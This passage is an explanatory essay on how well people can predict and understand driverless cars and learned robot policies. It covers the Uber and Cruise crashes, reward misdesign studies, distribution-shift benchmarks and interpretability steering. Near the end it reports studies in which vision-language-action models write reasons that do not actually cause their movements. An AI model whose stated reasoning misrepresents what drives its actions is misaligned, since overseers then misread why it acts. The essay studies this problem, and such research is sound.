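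After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, allowed for people crossing outside crosswalks, and no longer held back in emergencies. Uber then ran a newer version of the software on the sensor recordings from that night. It classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began to brake more than 4 seconds before it. This was a better test than Smith's criticism of simulations would suggest, because the recordings came from a real street, not a model of one. But the engineers knew what had happened, and the result covers only a single crossing.

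### A pull-over in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a person driving a Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, which General Motors controlled. The taxi hit her and stopped, but then, as Fortune (2024) describes, it started to pull over with her pinned underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

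Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the cause. IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* summarises its findings. Unlike Uber's software in Tempe, the taxi's software had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the Nissan before the collision. It then wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. The car was programmed to pull over to the outermost lane after a side collision, so it did that when it should have made an emergency stop. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent traced the car's movement after the impact to three errors. The software failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own position.

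Pulling over is sensible after most side collisions, because a car that stays in the middle of the road blocks traffic and may cause another crash. But the rule assumes that whatever hit the car is now beside or behind it, and that the software has identified the kind of collision correctly. The first assumption is reasonable as long as the second holds. Engineers could have proved that the program always pulls over after a side collision, and the proof would have been valid on the night of the crash.

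It is harder to establish who could have known. Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator a report by its law firm, Quinn Emanuel, which had interviewed 88 employees and contractors. But the lawyers were investigating what Cruise had told the authorities about the crash, and they left the safety of its cars to technical experts. Exponent analyzed the engineering, but Koopman (2024) notes that the public version of its analysis is redacted. It is therefore unclear from these documents whether any engineer at Cruise had warned that a person might be under a car when it pulled over.

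The general danger was public knowledge, however. The NTSB's report on the Tempe crash came out almost four years before the crash in San Francisco. It described how the impact pushed the woman under the Volvo, which carried her along before she came to rest 75 feet away. Anyone deciding what a driverless car should do after hitting something could have learned from the report that a person may be underneath. An ordinary driver would also think of this, or at least get out and look.

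Knowledge within a company doesn't automatically reach the people who need it, even after an accident. By the next morning, more than 100 people at Cruise knew that the taxi had dragged the woman. The employees who met regulators that day planned to show them a video of the whole accident and "let the video speak for itself", and assumed the regulators would ask about the dragging. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept the officials from seeing the video clearly, and nobody from Cruise pointed out what it showed.

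### Whether anyone has to know the whole program

Lin and colleagues argued that nobody can be certain what a command in a very large program will do, because no member of the team knows the entire program. One reply is that nobody needs to know all of it, because engineers divide large programs into modules, each with a limited job and an agreed way of exchanging data with the others. Someone who knows what data a module delivers can use the module without reading its code, much as a cook can use an oven without knowing how the thermostat works. Team members can also share what they know.

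Naur describes a case that supports this reply. A company sold a system for monitoring industrial production and adapted the system's program, about 200,000 lines long, for each customer. The programmers who installed it had worked with it full time for several years, since the design stage, and they diagnosed faults almost entirely from memory and the annotated code. The customers' programmers had the documentation and full guidance but regularly got stuck on problems that the company's programmers then solved easily. So a small group can know a large program very well. But these programmers were explaining faults that had already happened, and Naur doesn't say how many they had predicted.

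Naur also mentions a study of how well changes stayed within particular modules in a system that 500 programmers worked on. He complains that the study ignored how long each programmer had worked on the project, but it did report that programmers had sometimes put decisions in the wrong module. Dividing a program into modules helps people predict its behaviour only if they agree about what belongs in each module.

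Before the crash in Tempe, Uber's engineers correctly predicted that the Volvo's own emergency braking system would conflict with theirs. Both systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each might misread the other's signals, and the brake unit had no rule for which system to obey if both sent commands. The engineers didn't need to read all of Volvo's software to see this. They switched off Volvo's system whenever their own was driving, which avoided the conflict but removed a protection. Volvo's simulations suggest that its system might have prevented the collision or made it less severe. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency, and the two companies agreed on when each system would have priority.

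The most harmful interaction was between two simple rules. One discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its classification changed, and the other treated an object with no earlier positions as standing still. As a result, the program would often treat an object whose classification kept changing as stationary, however fast it was moving. Anyone who knew both rules could have worked this out in a minute, without knowing anything else about the program. Lin and colleagues were right that the parts of a program can interact in ways nobody has tested, but the program's size does not explain why nobody caught this interaction.

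To predict the crash, someone would have needed to know more than the two rules. They also had to know that a woman pushing a bicycle at night would make the classification change repeatedly, which they could not have learned from the code. With that information, they could have predicted the rest. An engineer who knew the emergency rule could have predicted that in the last 1.2 seconds the car would hold back for one second, then sound an alert and begin to slow down gently.

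## Robots whose behaviour is learned instead of written

Programmers wrote down Uber's two rules, so anyone who read them could work out how they would combine. Many of the leading robots of 2025 and 2026 have no written rules for most of what they do. Their computers turn camera images into movements by multiplying and adding a very large set of numbers. People wrote the short instructions for this arithmetic, but a training process set the numbers, which determine whether the robot picks up a cup or knocks it over.

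### Copying recorded movements

The most direct way to set the numbers is imitation. A person steers a robot's arms by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the arms' movements. The training program then adjusts the numbers until they produce, for each recorded image, roughly the movement the person made next.

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, also takes a spoken or typed instruction, such as "fold the towel". Engineers usually build one from a model that has already learned from the web how images and words go together. Some cars use VLAs too. XPENG (2026), a Chinese carmaker, announced in November that its cars and its humanoid robot share a VLA architecture.

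The American company Physical Intelligence published π0.7, one of the best documented VLAs, in April 2026. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) explain its engineers' decisions in *π0.7*. The engineers chose the architecture, which is the arrangement of the calculations. They took Gemma 3, a ready-made model for images and text with about 4 billion adjustable numbers, and attached a smaller network of 860 million that outputs movements. They also chose the data, which include recordings of people steering many kinds of robot, attempts by earlier models (including failures), videos of people doing tasks by hand, and material from the web. People rated robot recordings for quality from 1 to 5 and marked the stretches where the robot made a mistake.

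The engineers also chose what the training should aim for. It tries to make the average of this quantity, over all the recorded moments, as large as possible:

log π(movement | images, joint positions, instruction, labels)

Here π(…) is the probability that the policy gives to the movement the robot actually made at that moment. The training program calculates this for a batch of moments, works out for each adjustable number whether a slight increase or decrease would improve the result, changes them all a little, and moves on to the next batch. (The network that outputs movements uses an approximation of this formula.)

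Nobody chose the 5 billion numbers that training produced. Reading them at one per second would take almost 160 years, and no single number means "sleeve" or "fold", although researchers have some tools for looking inside such models.

When the robot is working, π0.7 receives images from up to four cameras, along with up to six earlier images from each, the positions of the robot's joints, and text. The text includes the labels from training. The engineers always set these to quality 5 and no mistakes, so that the model imitates the best recordings instead of the average one. The model then outputs the next 50 positions for the arms, which cover one second on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25, and by then the model has computed the next set from newer images. Simple hand-written code turns the positions into motor commands.

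So people still make many decisions, and some have large effects. Ai and colleagues trained eight versions of the model on laundry recordings, using the best 30%, the best 50%, the best 80% or all of them, each with and without labels. Adding worse recordings improved the robot when the model was trained with labels, but could make it worse without them.

DoNews' *NEO‑VLA推出原生视觉‑语言‑动作机器人策略* (2026) reports an even larger effect for NEO-VLA, a model from Nanyang Technological University, the company SenseTime and Ropedia. When the researchers used only robot movements in the last stage of training, the model lost its ability to understand and write text, and succeeded in only 10.7% of simulated tasks in altered surroundings. Its success rate was 69.4% when they mixed in exercises about images and text.

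### Movements drawn at random

If half of the recordings show the arm going around a cup on the left and half show it going around on the right, a policy that output the average movement would drive the arm straight into the cup. Many learned policies avoid this by giving each possible movement a probability, say 50% for left and 50% for right, and picking one at random according to those probabilities.

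π0.7 draws its movements by a method called flow matching. The computer starts with 50 random positions, which would only make the arm jerk about, and the network shifts them in five steps towards a movement like those in the recordings. Different random numbers at the start can lead to different movements. The robot may therefore pass the cup on the left on Monday and on the right on Tuesday, even if every image and joint position is identical.

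Engineers can make such a policy deterministic by using the same random numbers every time. This helps them reproduce a fault at a desk, but it would hardly help anyone predict the robot's movements in a kitchen, where no two images are exactly alike. Even with random draws, the broad result is still predictable. An onlooker may be quite sure that the arm will get past the cup without knowing on which side.

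### Learning from a score

Reinforcement learning can do without recordings. The program tries out actions and receives a reward, a number, after each one. The score of a run is the sum of its rewards:

score = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T

Training makes actions that led to high scores more probable, in order to find the policy with the highest average score. Engineers often train the policy in a simulator, because a real robot would take too long and break too often, and then copy the policy's numbers into the real robot. They write the simulator, the reward, the architecture and the procedure for adjusting the numbers.

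The reward specifies what the robot should do, but it is difficult to write one that captures what people want. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications in which researchers trained simulated or real cars by reinforcement learning, and studied ten of them closely. For nine of the ten, they could compare the reward for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with the reward for a car that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash the higher score.

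This is easy to do by accident. Imagine a reward of 1 point per metre and a penalty of 100 points for a collision. On a trip of 1 km, a car that crashes halfway earns 500 − 100 = 400 points, and a parked car earns 0. Raising the penalty to 1,000 points puts the crash at −500, below the parked car. But Knox and colleagues then asked how often the car may crash before the reward prefers to leave it parked. The answer is the success rate p at which the two options score the same:

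score(parked) = p · score(arrival) + (1 − p) · score(crash)

With these numbers, 0 = 1000p − 500(1 − p), so p is one third. Driving therefore scores higher than parking even for a car that crashes on almtwo trips out of three. The penalty would have to be about 100 million points for driving to score higher only when the car averages more than 100,000 km between crashes.

None of the nine published rewards required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. By Knox and colleagues' rough estimate, the strictest of them would still have approved of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that teenager. (One of the nine was for a racing video game, where this matters less.)

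Researchers choose such lenient rewards because a policy crashes all the time at the beginning of training, and with a huge penalty it may learn not to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it as the driving improves. Their results don't show that the trained cars drove like drunk teenagers. Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic tricks in the published policies, perhaps because the researchers who trained the cars had watched them and changed the reward whenever something looked wrong. All eight teams that described how they designed their rewards had used this kind of trial and error.

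Trial and error has its own problems. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) studies them in a much simpler setting. A simulated creature lives for 200 steps on a small grid, with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is for it to be hungry for as few steps as possible. The designer sets a numerical reward for each of four states: hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, and neither.

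Thirty people trained in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, had an hour to choose a reward and a learning method. A reward counted as correct if the best possible policy for it was also the best for the real aim. When the food and water were close together, 83% of the rewards were correct, compared with only 47% when they were at opposite corners.

One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and gave it 1 point, with −1 for being both, 0.3 for being only hungry and −0.35 for being only thirsty. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, which earns 0.3 points at every step. If the food is nine steps away, a trip that goes well earns about 2.7 points on the way there and 10 points while eating, since the creature becomes thirsty after ten steps on average, and then loses 9 points on the way back, when it is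 both hungry and thirsty. The trip earns less than 4 points in 28 steps, while drinking earns 8.4 in the same time. The participant's ranking of the four states sounds sensible, but training adds up the rewards over time. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of the participants had weighed the states in this way, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate.

The participants also tended to fit their rewards to the learning method they were using. Of the 22 who had tried several rewards and ended with one that was correct at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had earlier dropped a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard methods. That is a rather generous definition of overfitting, since Booth and colleagues ignored which method the participant had chosen. Their computer experiments are more convincing. With the same reward, one learning method achieved 232,055 steps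 without hunger out of a possible million, and another achieved 107. Over 30 repetitions, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000.

Real teams have more than an hour to design a reward, but a road is much harder to describe in four numbers than a grid with a few squares. Booth and colleagues' survey of 24 practitioners suggests that trial and error is common, since 92% had used it to design their latest reward. Someone who reads a reward therefore can't tell from it alone what the robot will do. They would also have to know the learning method, and to add up the rewards over whole runs, which most of the trained participants did not think of doing.

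### Whether anyone can foresee what a robot will learn

Lin and colleagues argued that designers who could predict what a robot would learn would just program it, but the model π0.7 is a counterexample. Its engineers already had specialised models that could fold laundry and plenty of recordings of folding, so they had good reason to expect the new model to fold shirts on the robots used in those recordings. But none of them could have written down the 50 arm positions that should follow a particular image of a crumpled sleeve.

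Lin and colleagues were right if they meant predicting every movement, but that doesn't settle how well people can predict what matters to them.

Designers sometimes predict learned behaviour badly. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects stories from researchers who used simulated evolution, which works from a score as reinforcement learning does. One team wanted a six-legged robot that could keep walking with a broken leg. They set a percentage of time for each foot to touch the ground, and used a simulator to search for the fastest way to walk with every combination of percentages. The team assumed that walking with 0% for all six feet was impossible, but the search found a way, in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

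In another project, researchers disabled a robot's gripper so that it could not open, and expected that the arm could only push a small box around clumsily. The search found a way to hit the box so that the box forced the fingers apart and ended up firmly between them.

Both programs did what the researchers had asked for. The researchers were wrong about what was possible, and in the second case they had relied on a physical restriction that didn't hold. These stories show that the people who write the score can be confident and wrong, but not how often this happens, because people collected them for being surprising.

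The models of 2026 still produce surprises, some of them welcome. *π0.7* (2026), Physical Intelligence's own account of its model of that name, describes an industrial robot with two heavy arms that the company had never recorded folding laundry. "To our surprise", the company writes, π0.7 could fold laundry with it consistently. People operating smaller robots had often approached the cloth with a tilted gripper, but the model brought the larger robot's gripper down vertically, which suits that robot's arms better. It folded shirts successfully 80% of the time. Ten experienced human operators, who had also never folded a shirt with this robot, succeeded 80.6% of the time.

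The engineers also wondered where the model's knowledge of air fryers came from. After a lot of searching, they found two recordings in which a robot pushes or moves an air fryer's basket, and some from a public collection. They thought part of the knowledge probably also came from images and text on the web. So the people who selected the data could only partly explain where the ability came from. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence began to let customers train its latest models further on their own recordings, so no single group will have chosen all the data for a robot trained this way.

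### When the light, the camera or the words change

Lin and colleagues also gave a better reason for their worry. Robots learn partly because designers cannot foresee every situation, so a robot with learned behaviour will meet situations that neither its designers nor its training covered. Engineers call the difference between the situations in training and those in use a distribution shift.

The usual test of this is LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles objects. The best models now succeed more than 95% of the time on its standard tasks. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) alters these tasks with seven kinds of change, as *See What Matters* (2026) explains. For example, the designers moved or turned the camera, started the robot with its joints at random angles, or had a language model add distracting details to the instruction. LIBERO-Plus has 10,030 altered tasks in all.

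The table gives success rates in per cent. The figures for OpenVLA and its retrained version, OpenVLA-OFT, come from the 2025 test. MCF-Proto is the model in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (May 2026).

| What changed | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | MCF-Proto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 0.8 | 56.4 | 69.7 |
| Robot's starting position | 3.5 | 31.9 | 66.0 |
| Wording | 23.0 | 79.5 | 80.1 |
| Lighting | 8.1 | 88.7 | 98.3 |
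| Background | 34.8 | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| Image noise | 15.2 | 75.8 | 84.0 |
| Layout of objects | 28.5 | 74.2 | 82.1 |

The improvement is large and has continued. In *RoboSeed* (October 2026), the model ABot-M0 succeeded in 96.75% of the standard tasks and, without further training, in 80.03% of the altered ones. NEO-VLA reached 95.3% and 89.7%, respectively, according to DoNews. OpenVLA failed more than four times out of five, so judging these robots by its results alone would badly underestimate them.

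It is harder to guess which changes will cause trouble. Switching on a lamp and moving the camera slightly to one side both seem minor to a person, but all three models in the table coped worst with a moved camera and a different starting position. The contrast between lighting and camera changes was largest for the small model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which has only 56 million numbers. Its success rate fell by 1.6 points when the lighting changed and by 78.8 points, to 9.8%, when the camera moved.

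According to *AnyCamVLA* (2026), the camera matters so much because these models work from flat images with no explicit information about where the camera is, so they become tied to the viewpoints in their training. If a cup in the centre of the picture was always 30 cm in front of the gripper, a model can learn to reach 30 cm forward, and it will reach for the wrong place after someone turns the camera. MCF-Proto therefore expresses movements relative to what is in the image instead of in fixed room coordinates, and its largest gains came where the camera or the robot had moved. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) goes further with a model that keeps estimating the camera's position. The researchers trained it on recordings from five camera positions and demonstrated it on a real robot while a person moved the camera by hand.

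More severe changes don't always make a robot perform worse. *LIBERO-MOR* (November 2026) applies each change at three levels of severity. For GR00T-N1.7, a model from the chip company Nvidia, success fell from 63% to 46% and then 29% as the camera moved further. Typing errors in the instruction lowered it from 61% to 42.5%, but rephrasing the instruction made almost no difference. When the testers added distracting objects, success rose from 72% at the mildest level to 81.5% at the most severe. The results come in steps of half a percentage point, which suggests about 200 runs for each, so chance can explain a few points of that rise but probably not all of it. I doubt many engineers would have predicted the rise.

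A learned robot can also fail by ignoring its instructions. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a pilot test on a real robot. The researchers put the same four objects in the same arrangement every time and asked for one of six things, four pick-ups and two stackings. Because the scene never changed, only the instruction indicated which task to do. The unmodified model, VLA-Adapter, made the same movement whatever the instruction was, and that movement completed none of the six tasks. With the researchers' changes, the robot succeeded 50% of the time with the original wording and 40% with rephrased instructions.

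A model can easily learn to ignore instructions if the recordings always show the same action in the same scene, because the image alone is then enough to predict the movement. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 for this. In their recordings, robots clearing tables always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. When told to do the opposite, π0.7 did much better than the company's earlier models, which struggled.

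Outside a laboratory, several things usually change at once. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-GAUGE*, tested twelve VLAs in simulation under combinations of changes. The average robustness score was 16.5 when the changes came from one category and 2.9 when they came from three. They also gave the models new tasks without further training. The average success rate was 32.9% for tasks similar to those in training and 7.2% for tasks that went beyond them. SimpleVLA-RL, which had scored 99.1% on LIBERO, scored 8.0% overall in these tests, so its LIBERO score was a poor guide to its performance elsewhere.

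Xiao and colleagues then used the results to choose extra training data that targeted the weaknesses of π0.5, a predecessor of π0.7. In situations they had kept out of this training, the model's success at new tasks rose by 72.4 points, and its robustness to one combination of changes rose by 31.8. Training on single changes from LIBERO-Plus had used more recordings but raised that robustness by only 10.9 points. Engineers can therefore repair many of these weaknesses quite quickly, but they first have to find them by testing.

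Tests on real robots are rarer and smaller. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training, and 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks or on familiar tasks with a new robot. These rates are far higher than the 7.2% in *VLA-GAUGE*, but the company chose its own tasks, so the results are hard to compare.

Ai and colleagues also admit that they can't say for certain which tasks are new to the model. They know which ones they did not deliberately record, but the data contain so many scenes that related skills may well be among them. This makes it hard to forecast how the robot will do in a particular kitchen. The forecast should be above 90% if the task is familiar and perhaps 70% if it isn't, and the people who trained the robot may not know which applies.

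## What it takes to understand why a robot acted

Someone can understand a robot in some respects and not in others, so it helps to ask separately whether they can

- describe what the robot did, including any pattern in its movements
- name the cause, meaning something without which the robot would have acted differently
- predict what the robot will do in a situation where they have never seen it
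- change one part of the robot and get the effect they expected

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) describes a learned policy that put a can of alphabet soup into a basket on command. Anyone watching could have described what the robot did, and most people would have added that it was aiming for the basket. But when the basket was five centimetres further to the left, the robot put the soup on the floor. An accurate description of the first run was not enough to predict the second.

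People can also correctly predict what a robot will do without knowing the cause. For example, an owner may know that the robot vacuum will get stuck under the sofa but not why.

### What people work out by watching

Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, tested how well people understand an unfamiliar robot. Their robot, R5, is a cheap tracked machine that searches an area for people. Its hand-written program has six goals: sleeping to save the battery, protecting the motors, looking ahead while moving, detecting a human, backing away from close obstacles and roaming. Each goal has a priority and a condition, and the robot acts on the highest-priority goal whose condition holds. For example, it sleeps only near an obstacle, so that nobody trips over it in the open.

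Wortham and colleagues also built a display that shows a labelled diagram of the six goals and highlights the active one. In the first experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video of R5, and 23 of them also saw the diagram. In the second, 55 adult visitors to a science centre in Bristol watched the robot itself for at least three minutes, and the display was switched on for 27 of the visitors. Everyone then wrote in their own words what the robot's task was, why its lights flashed and what the researcher beside it was doing. A marker scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 for accuracy without knowing which group it came from.

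| Average score | Without display | With display |
|---|---|---|
| Video | 1.86 | 3.39 |
| Robot in front of them | 1.89 | 3.52 |

The display nearly doubled the scores, and in both experiments the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The maximum score was 6 in the first experiment. In the second, the researchers also counted a question about why R5 sometimes stopped, so the maximum should have been 8, though their table still gives 6.

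Even with the display, people missed at least four points in ten. This is a weak result, because the labels nearly stated the answers. One of the goals on the screen was "Detect Human", yet some participants with degrees in science or engineering still thought that R5 was making a 3D map or looking for certain colours. In the science centre, 89% of those who saw the display believed they understood what the robot was trying to do, far more than their answers justified. Participants also only had to describe what R5 was doing and name causes. They did not have to predict, for instance, whether it would mistake a dog for a person. It probably would, because it detects people by their heat.

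People can also tell two robots apart and still miss what makes them different. In *Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, Scheunemann, Salge and Dautenhahn (2019) had 16 people, mostly university staff and students who knew robots well, spend about ten minutes with each of two versions of a small rolling robot. A fixed neural network controlled the reactive version. The adaptive version started with the same network but kept adjusting it to make the robot's sensor readings both varied and predictable from earlier ones. Fourteen people described the two differently. The reactive robot mostly rolled in circles and almost always turned left after hitting a wall, which made its next turn predictable, but only two people mentioned the circling.

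Scheunemann and colleagues expected people to rate the adaptive robot as more intelligent than the reactive one. If anything, people rated it lower, but the study had so few participants that chance could explain every difference in the ratings. Some people preferred the reactive robot because its steady pattern made it easier to keep on the table.

A description of an AI can also trigger beliefs that people already hold. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, asked 254 American adults to read about a fictional AI assistant called Corion. Half read that it could turn itself on, act independently and change its own goals, and the other half read that it could not. Those who read about the independent Corion rated its capacity to sense and feel things such as pain about 30 points higher on a 100-point scale, although being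 able to act independently doesn't imply being able to feel pain. They also rated AI in general as slightly more harmful, by about half a point out of seven, but were not significantly more in favour of banning advanced AI.

Corion is not a robot, and nobody in the experiment had to predict what it would do. But if calling a delivery robot "autonomous" has the same effect, people will credit it with feelings, which won't help them predict whether it will stop at the kerb.

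### Whether explanations improve predictions

R5's display is a kind of explanation. Explanations are usually tested by asking people whether they found them helpful, but Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations improved people's predictions. Their programs classified film reviews as positive or negative, or estimated people's incomes from census data. Participants predicted a program's output for new cases, or how the output would change if a case were slightly altered. Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation and found clear evidence of help in very few combinations of explanation and test. People's ratings of an explanation also did not predict how much it helped them.

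That result is a reason for caution about newer work with robots. NYU's *Seeing Through a Robot's Eyes* describes an augmented-reality display that draws information about a robot over the wearer's view of the room. Participants had to identify the robot's goals, recognise obstacles and predict which areas would remain safe for people to stand in. They scored 86.5% on average, and more than 96% said that the display improved their understanding of what the robot was about to do. The questions are good because they include predictions. But people can recognise obstacles without a display, so measuring how much it helped requires comparing their score with that of a group that didn't use it. The 96% figure is based on participants' own ratings, a kind of evidence that Hase and Bansal found uninformative.

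An explanation can also mislead people by being wrong about the robot, especially when the robot's own computer writes it.

### Robots that write down their reasons

Before each movement, some learned policies produce a short text that describes the scene and states what to do next. Developers hope that people can read this text to find out why the robot is about to act, and correct it when it is wrong. This works only if the text helps cause the movement. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves the robot's performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the robot arrived at its action. One test of faithfulness is to overwrite "keep lane" with "turn right" and see whether the car turns right.

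In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran tests like this on two models. One of them, Alpamayo 1.5, drives a simulated car. In one scene, the model's written reason for accelerating was that the light was green for traffic going straight, but the car was turning left and the left-turn arrow was yellow. When the researchers replaced this with a correct text about stopping for the arrow, the planned route changed and the car slowed down.

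They then built a second model that estimates, while the first is still writing, how likely the text is to be correct. When the estimate is low, the second model shifts the choice of the next word. This raised the share of driving texts that an AI model judged correct from 75.9% to 90.0%. When another AI model judged a smaller sample, the share rose from 67.8% to 79.5%.

The car also had fewer collisions, 32 instead of 46, in the 300 simulated drives where the unaided car had strayed furthest from the recorded route. Luck is probably not the main explanation, because a rival method, which chose the best of four finished texts, had 46 collisions on the same drives. Some improvement was to be expected, though, since the researchers had picked drives where the car had done badly, perhaps partly through bad luck. Across all 888 drives, the collision rate fell only from 16.2% to 15.3%, which could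 be chance.

The second model, DeepThinkVLA, controls a robot arm. The corrections raised the share of correct statements about whether the gripper was holding something from 69.3% to 90.2%, but they did not improve the arm's success rate, which went from 78.9% to 78.3% in 1,509 simulated runs. Karnik and colleagues also compared the unaided model's announcements with the gripper's movements. After an announced grasp or release, the gripper moved in the announced direction during the next ten steps only 9.0% of the time. It moved the opposite way 14.9% of the time and otherwise stayed within 2 mm of where it was.

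Many of the cases in which the gripper didn't move may be harmless, because the text can mention a grasp before the arm reaches the object. The contradictions are harder to dismiss, because after texts that mentioned a release, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened.

Finally, they replaced the arm's texts, running 100 simulations with each kind of replacement. The arm succeeded in 86% of runs with its own texts, 89% with correct ones, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no text. These differences are small enough to be chance. Replacing a text with gibberish changed the gripper's commands 22% of the time, so the text had some influence, but the changes did not follow its meaning. The texts are therefore a poor guide to the gripper's next movement.

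The same model's text can matter more when the camera image doesn't show which task to do. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) tested DeepThinkVLA in a scene that suits ten different tasks. They gave it instructions that named the wrong objects, and found that supplying the text it writes for the right instruction raised its success rate by 47.8 percentage points. The text therefore probably guides the arm when the image isn't enough to identify the task, and has much less effect when it is.

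The way developers train such models helps to explain this. As *Do What You Say* (2025) sets out, training reduces a weighted sum of two errors:

total error = a · (error in the text) + b · (error in the movement), where a + b = 1

A model can make both errors small without connecting the text to the movement. *ARC* (2026) reports that a model can learn to write the required text while still choosing its movements from the images. When the researchers trained a model on texts that link each action to its intended effect, the part that produces movements gave much more weight to the text. That is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the text influences the movement. Only changing the text can show whether the movement depends on it.

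Even in driving, the text a model gives to explain an action is only loosely linked to the action itself. Foutter and colleagues compared two versions of an Alpamayo model, from before and after a stage of reinforcement learning, on 200 scenes. The later version often planned a better route even when its text was no better, or worse. They also show that a text can fit the scene and the movement at every step and still play no part in producing the movement, much as a passenger can give a good reason for every turn the driver makes. To address this, they edit the scene. If a car changes lanes and the text gives a fallen tree as the reason, removing the tree from the picture should make the car go straight on. After they trained a model to keep its texts consistent with the scene and the action, it responded to such edits 1.6 times as well as a leading model.

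### Looking inside a learned policy

If a robot's text may not cause its movement, researchers can look for the cause in its calculations. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) notes that only a handful of works have done this for robots, and the mechanisms are still largely not understood.

A vision-language-action model processes its images and instruction in a series of layers. In each layer, one part of the calculation has the form

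output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

Each v is a list of numbers that stays the same after training, and each a is a weight that depends on the current images and instruction. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, used the fact that each v makes the model more likely to produce certain words. In the language model underneath the robot model π0, for instance, one v makes "mouse", "keyboard" and "keys" more likely. They collected the vs whose words were about slowness, fixed their weights at a chosen value, and let the rest of the calculation run as usual.

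In simulation, researchers amplified vectors for "fast" or "slow" in a model called OpenVLA. Its arm moved about 28% further on average with the "fast" vectors amplified than with the "slow" ones. Amplifying the vectors for "up" also moved the arm, but changing only the early layers barely moved it.

Häon and colleagues then tried π0-FAST, a relative of π0, on a real UR5 arm, with ten runs for each setting. When they turned up the "low" value vectors, the arm carried a toy penguin to a basket at a lower height than with any other setting. In a second task, with a toy seal, turning up the "slow" vectors gave the slowest movements, but the researchers only recorded these as the altered model's proposals while the arm followed the unaltered model. The "high" and "fast" vectors made no clear difference in either task. The researchers suggest that the model may already count its normal movements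 as high and fast. That is possible, but they had expected a difference. Changing the vectors therefore had the expected effect for two of the four ideas.

Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, start from behaviour instead of words. They record the model's internal numbers, x, in many runs, label each run with what the robot did, and fit a simple formula that recovers the label from x:

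reading = w · x + b

While the robot works, they check the reading. If it is off target, they add the smallest change to x that puts it right:

change = (target − reading) · w / |w|²

They tested this with the model π0.5 on a real arm, with 50 runs per method. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the arm did what the researchers wanted. "Word method" is the method Häon and colleagues used.

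| Wanted behaviour | Unaltered | Reworded instruction | Word method | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a full coffee mug by its handle | 14 | 46 | 38 | 74 |
| Choose a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | 52 | 40 | 64 | 100 |
| Choose a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48 | 62 | 94 | 100 |

These are strong results for such a simple change. But in 13 of the 50 runs with the mug, the arm still grasped the rim and put a finger in the coffee. In a simulated task where the arm was supposed to hold a wine bottle by its base, the word method lowered the share of correct grasps from 28% to 3%. The formula also finds only what somebody has thought to label. Engineers can use it to change how the arm holds a mug without learning why the unaltered arm grasped the rim 86% of the time.

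Grant and colleagues tried to find out whether a policy moves towards an object or towards a place. They recorded the internal activity of one policy, π0.5, during one task and pasted it into the model while the robot faced a different scene with a different instruction. In simulation, the arm followed the path of the recorded task 99.6% of the time with π0.5, but only 52% with SmolVLA and 57% with GR00T N1.5. On a real UR10e arm, π0.5 carried out the recorded task in 26 of 26 runs in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. It never did so without the pasted activity. When the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 cm, the arm went to the old position in all 50 runs and closed its gripper on empty air or on whatever block was there.

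They conclude that the model stores movements as fixed positions in the workspace. This is less certain than it looks from the numbers, because they pasted the recorded activity into two of the last layers of the part that produces movements, and by then the model may already have computed the object's position from the image. Activity recorded at that stage would send the arm to the old position even if the model had located the object from the image. Without the pasted activity, the real arm did go to the moved object. The soup on the floor is better evidence for their view, because nobody had altered the model's computation in that case.

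They also found that information can be present in a model without guiding it. A simple formula applied to activity in the late layers identified the kind of instruction each model had received with over 99% accuracy. Yet when the researchers told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 runs. Anyone who found the instruction in the model's activity and concluded that it caused the robot's action would have been wrong.

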